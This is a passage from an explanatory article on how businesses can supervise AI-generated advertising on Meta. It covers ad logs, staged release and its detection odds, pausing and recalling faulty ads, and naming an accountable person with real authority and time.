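Meta already provides a partial public record of its ads. *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* says the Ad Library shows all ads currently running and keeps ads about politics and social issues for seven years. Meta makes no similar promise there for an ordinary clothing ad that has stopped running, so a marketer who hears about a strange picture a week later may be unable to find it.

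A log helps with supervision only if someone reads it. Fowler could have listed every shirt he sold, and his whole catalogue was public, but he had assigned nobody to read it.

### Staged release

A business can limit the harm from an unknown fault by showing a new design to a small group first, but how well this works depends on what it measures during that stage. Suppose one viewer in 5,000 complains about an offensive ad. If the first stage has 1,000 views, there is an 18% chance of any complaint, so the ad will probably move on to the full audience. The business would need about 15,000 views, already a sizeable release, for a 95% chance of a complaint. A person checking the ad before the second stage would need five seconds to see the problem.

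Meta's tests on a small share of impressions resemble a staged release, but if the software measures only clicks, the wrongly advertised half-price offer will pass easily. The business should therefore require a separate check before the ad is shown to more people, such as a person's approval or an automatic comparison of every price in the ad with the price list. The check should be strictest for claims about prices, safety and the product itself, where a mistake can cost a customer money.

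Staging works less well if each design goes to one person, because there is no larger audience to protect. The business instead has to test the generator on a varied set of requests and stage the release of each new version of the model.

### Stopping and recalling designs

When Gold's agency finds an unacceptable ad, it pauses the ad, disables the feature, restores the approved version and checks the live ad again after republishing. It can restore the approved version only if someone kept a copy. The final check is needed because other advertisers have seen features come back on, so an "off" setting is weak evidence that a feature is still disabled.

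Speed matters most when the harm grows with time. A mistaken offer of free goods that brings in 50 orders an hour will have brought in 600 by the end of a 12-hour night. Someone therefore has to be able to stop the ads at night and at weekends without waiting for the platform to answer. In November 2025, six advertisers told AdExchanger that their attempts to reach a person at Meta about problems had largely failed. A European ad buyer said that the repairs were often quick and easy, but that it was hard to get someone at Meta to act.

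By the time a business stops an ad, people have already seen it, and some may have bought something because of it. The business can find those customers only if it recorded which variant each of them saw. It can then correct the claim, honour the discount or refund the purchase. An engineering firm similarly needs to record the serial numbers of the machines that contain each version of a part, and replacing a bracket costs far more than deleting an ad.

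Holding a design until someone approves it is safer than relying on someone to stop it quickly after its release. A generator could hold any design with a new price or a changed product. Holding every design would sacrifice much of the speed that made the generator attractive, so it makes sense to hold only those that could do serious or irreversible harm.

### A person who answers for the result

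Halter told Gray that the brand and its agency remain accountable for whatever reaches the public. In practice, it may be unclear who is accountable within them. National Law Review points out that many organisations don't know how many Meta pages and ad accounts carry their brand, because marketing teams and outside agencies often own them. A business can at least list its accounts and name one person responsible for each.

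That person needs access to the log, the authority to refuse or stop a release, and paid time to do the work. Gold expects agencies and clients will eventually have to include such checking in their contracts. The platform also has to report new features before it applies them, because nobody can be accountable for a change they could not have known about.

Naming someone without providing these things mainly gives the business a person to blame. At five seconds each, someone with one hour a week can read 720 ads. If the software produces 25,000 versions that week, the named person will see fewer than 3% of them. That person should be free to hold back the rest, or to approve them based on a sample and state the risk in writing to whoever asked for so many.
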